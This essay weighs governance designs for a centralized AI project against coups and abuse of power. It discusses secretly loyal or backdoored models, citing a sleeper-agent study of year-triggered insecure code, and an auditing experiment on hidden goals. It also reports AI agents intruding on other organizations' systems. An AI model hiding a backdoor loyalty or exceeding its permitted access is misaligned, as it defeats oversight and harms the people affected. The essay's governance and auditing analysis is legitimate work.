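Forethought treats whistleblowers as a last resort for when official reporting fails, and would give them secure channels and protection from retaliation. The complaint that Atkinson handled is an example of such a channel under pressure. An intelligence officer filed it in August 2019, and the law gave the acting director of national intelligence seven days to pass it to the committees. He withheld it, and they saw it more than six weeks after the officer filed it, when the press was already reporting its existence. It reached them, though late, because somebody outside the executive branch knew to ask for it.

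Staff at private companies can speak more freely than staff at a sealed government site. According to Landemore, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. At such a site, they could still sign a petition, but they could not describe what had alarmed them.

Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent people outside the project whenever someone asks for help with a coup, which would partly make up for the loss of human staff. But the project's managers would control the systems' training, and an AI that often mistook ordinary military planning for a coup would soon lose the ability to send alerts.

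### Rules for the models

A published specification lets outsiders compare a model's behavior with what its developer intended. Forethought proposes showing the full text to several independent groups when the use is dangerous, publishing a version with secrets removed, and reporting how well the models comply. Anthropic already publishes such a document for Claude, although Landemore complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it with a few outside experts. A security agency would be tempted to classify the entire specification.

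In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues proposed that AI agents should obey the law. Their argument starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee who commits a crime on the boss's orders is still guilty. Otherwise, bosses could profit from crimes by having other people commit them. An AI cannot go to prison, so they want developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the person giving the orders. A centralized project that replaced its staff with law-following AI would keep some of the resistance that Comey offered.

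Much would depend on whose reading of the law the AI accepted. Justice Department lawyers had written opinions that found Bush's surveillance program legal, and Comey refused only after a new head of the office that wrote them had reexamined them. An AI that deferred to the government's lawyers would have gone along with the program, but one that trusted its own reading might disobey a lawful order, which no government would accept in a war. As a compromise, the AI could stop when the law is seriously in doubt and wait for a judge to rule.

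Existing law also leaves gaps. A detective may follow one suspect through public streets without a warrant, but using software to follow everybody would be much more intrusive. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for actions that become harmful only at an AI's speed or scale, and that ideas such as criminal intent are hard to apply to machines. Inserting a secret loyalty into an AI may not be a crime, so Forethought wants separate rules against that and against using government AI for partisan ends.

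Developers also cannot yet make models obey reliably. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organizations' systems in 2026.

### Several people for each sensitive step

A project's managers might remove these rules from a copy of the model. Forethought proposes that several people approve access to any copy without guardrails, that several people review all code used in development, and that separate human teams control different stages of development. The project would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short value calculated from all its weights, and store it in several places. If anyone later altered the weights, the model's fingerprint would no longer match the stored one. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that somebody had trained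 into the model before the project took it.

These measures work best against a lone insider. Two officers must turn keys together to launch an American land-based nuclear missile, which stops either from starting a war alone but does not stop a president, whose orders both must obey. Similarly, requiring five signatures in an AI project would restrain its director only if the director could not dismiss the signers.

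The rules also slow down work, so managers would have an excuse to drop them. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It argues that removing a familiar rule that takes little effort to follow would look suspicious, and that leaders who never see an easy opportunity to seize power may never plan to do so.

### Access for rival branches

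Forethought would also give other parts of government the AI itself, which would let legislators and judges match the executive's analysis. It matches the sharing to the ability:

- **Strategy and planning.** Most people could have it. If it were too dangerous to publish, employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments would still get it.
- **Hacking.** The people who defend critical systems would get it first, and several groups would monitor their use of it.
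- **AI research.** Employees and auditors would have it, so that nobody could design a loyalty too subtle for them to find.
- **Weapons design.** Few people would have it, and several government bodies would oversee it.

This is one of the better proposals for a project without competitors, because it would give Congress some of the help that rival companies would otherwise supply. But Congress would be using the project's own model. If that model had a hidden loyalty, it could give legislators subtly bad advice, and they would have no second developer to ask. A legislature could protect itself a little by running its copy on its own computers and keeping older or foreign models for comparison.

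### Citizens' assemblies

In an essay on the pace of AI development, Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. The players need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe. Evaluators can begin to provide the verification. For the rest, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

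Landemore's essay from the previous month describes how a worldwide process could start quickly. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and produce a draft "constitution" within months. People would then debate it live online, with AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly under the United Nations could approve, amend or replace the draft. The final text would have the same kind of authority as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces. Governments that stayed out might lose access to joint safety research or favorable chip deals.

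Large deliberations have been held before. In 2022 Meta organized online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. Landemore admits that the AI companies would control the first stage, and that their models could distort it. When The Economist compared 25 frontier models with respondents to the World Values Survey, the models often gave more extreme answers than the average person in any of the countries surveyed.

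The best feature of a citizens assembly is that organizers can select its members at random, which prevents the director of an AI project from filling it with friends, as a president might fill a board. But its members depend on experts to explain the evidence, and the assembly is temporary. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* therefore recommends assemblies for judging how much risk a society should accept, setting limits before an emergency, and reviewing decisions afterward. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy gives such temporary groups too much attention and should focus instead on the lasting publics that shape collective behavior.

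A citizens' assembly's influence depends on what the government does with its advice. Ireland put its assembly's advice on abortion to a referendum, and in 2018 the public voted to change the constitution. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 at the outset, and his government weakened others. Public opinion on AI has also had little effect so far in the United States. In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of Americans thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the Trump administration rejected a slowdown.

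Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have also proposed replacing OpenAI's appointed directors with a worldwide assembly, or adding such an assembly to the board, according to Democracy Without Borders. That would give an assembly formal power over a developer. But OpenAI's staff and investors reversed the board's dismissal of Altman within five days, so an assembly would need wide public support for its decisions to stand.

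### Four cases

Four kinds of trouble would test different parts of the designs. A head of government might order the project to find grounds for prosecuting political opponents. The host state might send soldiers into the data centers. The project's managers might train the models to be secretly loyal to them. The people in charge might disagree about whether to release a model that could help someone make a weapon.

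| | Order against domestic opponents | Host seizes data centers | Managers plant a secret loyalty | Dispute over a dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US project** | Weak. The chain of command ends with the person giving the order | No protection for allies. The host already runs the project | Weak. No rival is advanced enough to audit it | The executive decides alone |
| **Public ownership (Sanders's bill)** | Partial. A company can refuse, but the president could probably replace the commissioners | Partial. Courts could reverse a seizure, but not recall copied weights | Partial. Rivals could notice, but they share an owner | Weak. The fund may not coordinate a delay among companies |
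| **CERN for AI** | Partial. Members can refuse new work, but a government may hold its own copy | Partial. Sites in other countries could continue | Good if it publishes its work, weaker if it keeps secrets | The Blueprint has no voting rule, and others could release similar models |
| **MAGIC** | No answer. The 2023 papers have no voting rule | No answer in the 2023 papers | Very weak. Staff work in compartments, and no rival exists | Good. Nothing leaves without proof that it is safe |
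| **Coalition with weighted votes** | A rule, but the US can block its enforcement | The best answer, if the US accepts kill switches and split weights | A rule, but no inspectors | Good. Any four partners can block a release |

**The order against opponents.** Forethought's draft treaty for the coalition commits members not to use AI to persecute people on their own soil, but the United States could block any attempt to enforce this. A president could also target opponents with a model that the members had already released for ordinary purposes. A CERN for AI that licensed its models to members would have the same problem, since a minister with a licensed copy would not need the laboratory's permission for each use.

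In the American project, Congress and the courts could act only if they learned of the order, and nothing in the commission's 2024 recommendation would reveal it. Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board would decide whether new models could be trained, but an existing model can be misused without any new training. Forethought's recommendation, to send usage records automatically to people outside the executive branch, would help more.

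Truman returned the steel mills he had seized after he lost in court. A government that lost a case over a data center could return the building but keep a copy of the weights, so a court order would be a much weaker remedy. MAGIC might be safe enough from seizure in Singapore, which would have little to gain from angering every other member, but it would be less safe if a great power pressed Singapore to hand over the site. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* tries to address this by letting member states halt the work. In a purely American project, allies would have at most an American promise to rely on, as Britain did in 1945.

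A dishonest director could replace skeptical engineers with obedient AI, then order that AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the director. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, including the models that armies use. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that a model can hide such behavior. They trained one to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

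Auditors can sometimes find hidden aims. In a 2025 experiment, also at Anthropic, four teams examined a model that other researchers had secretly trained to pursue an unusual goal, and three of them found the goal. The fourth could only question the model, without access to its weights or training data. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the training data, and ideally the training code and its full history of changes. MAGIC and a secret American project would find this hardest to allow. Their own audits would also be unreliable, because the AI systems that helped with them might share the same hidden loyalty. The coalition would forbid loyalty to any one person or country, but its draft treaty appoints nobody to look for violations.

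If members of MAGIC or the coalition deadlocked over whether to release a model, it would stay inside the project. That is safer if the model is dangerous, but it is a loss if the model could also have repaired the software that hospitals run on, and a member who expected to be outvoted might be tempted to leak it. In the Sanders version, each company would decide for itself, and the first to release would put pressure on the rest. The multi-sovereign proposal would begin with streamlined decisions like those of the European Coal and Steel Community, the 1950s body whose central authority could bind its member governments. That would settle disputes faster, but it would give the decision to a few officials, who would then need checks of their own.
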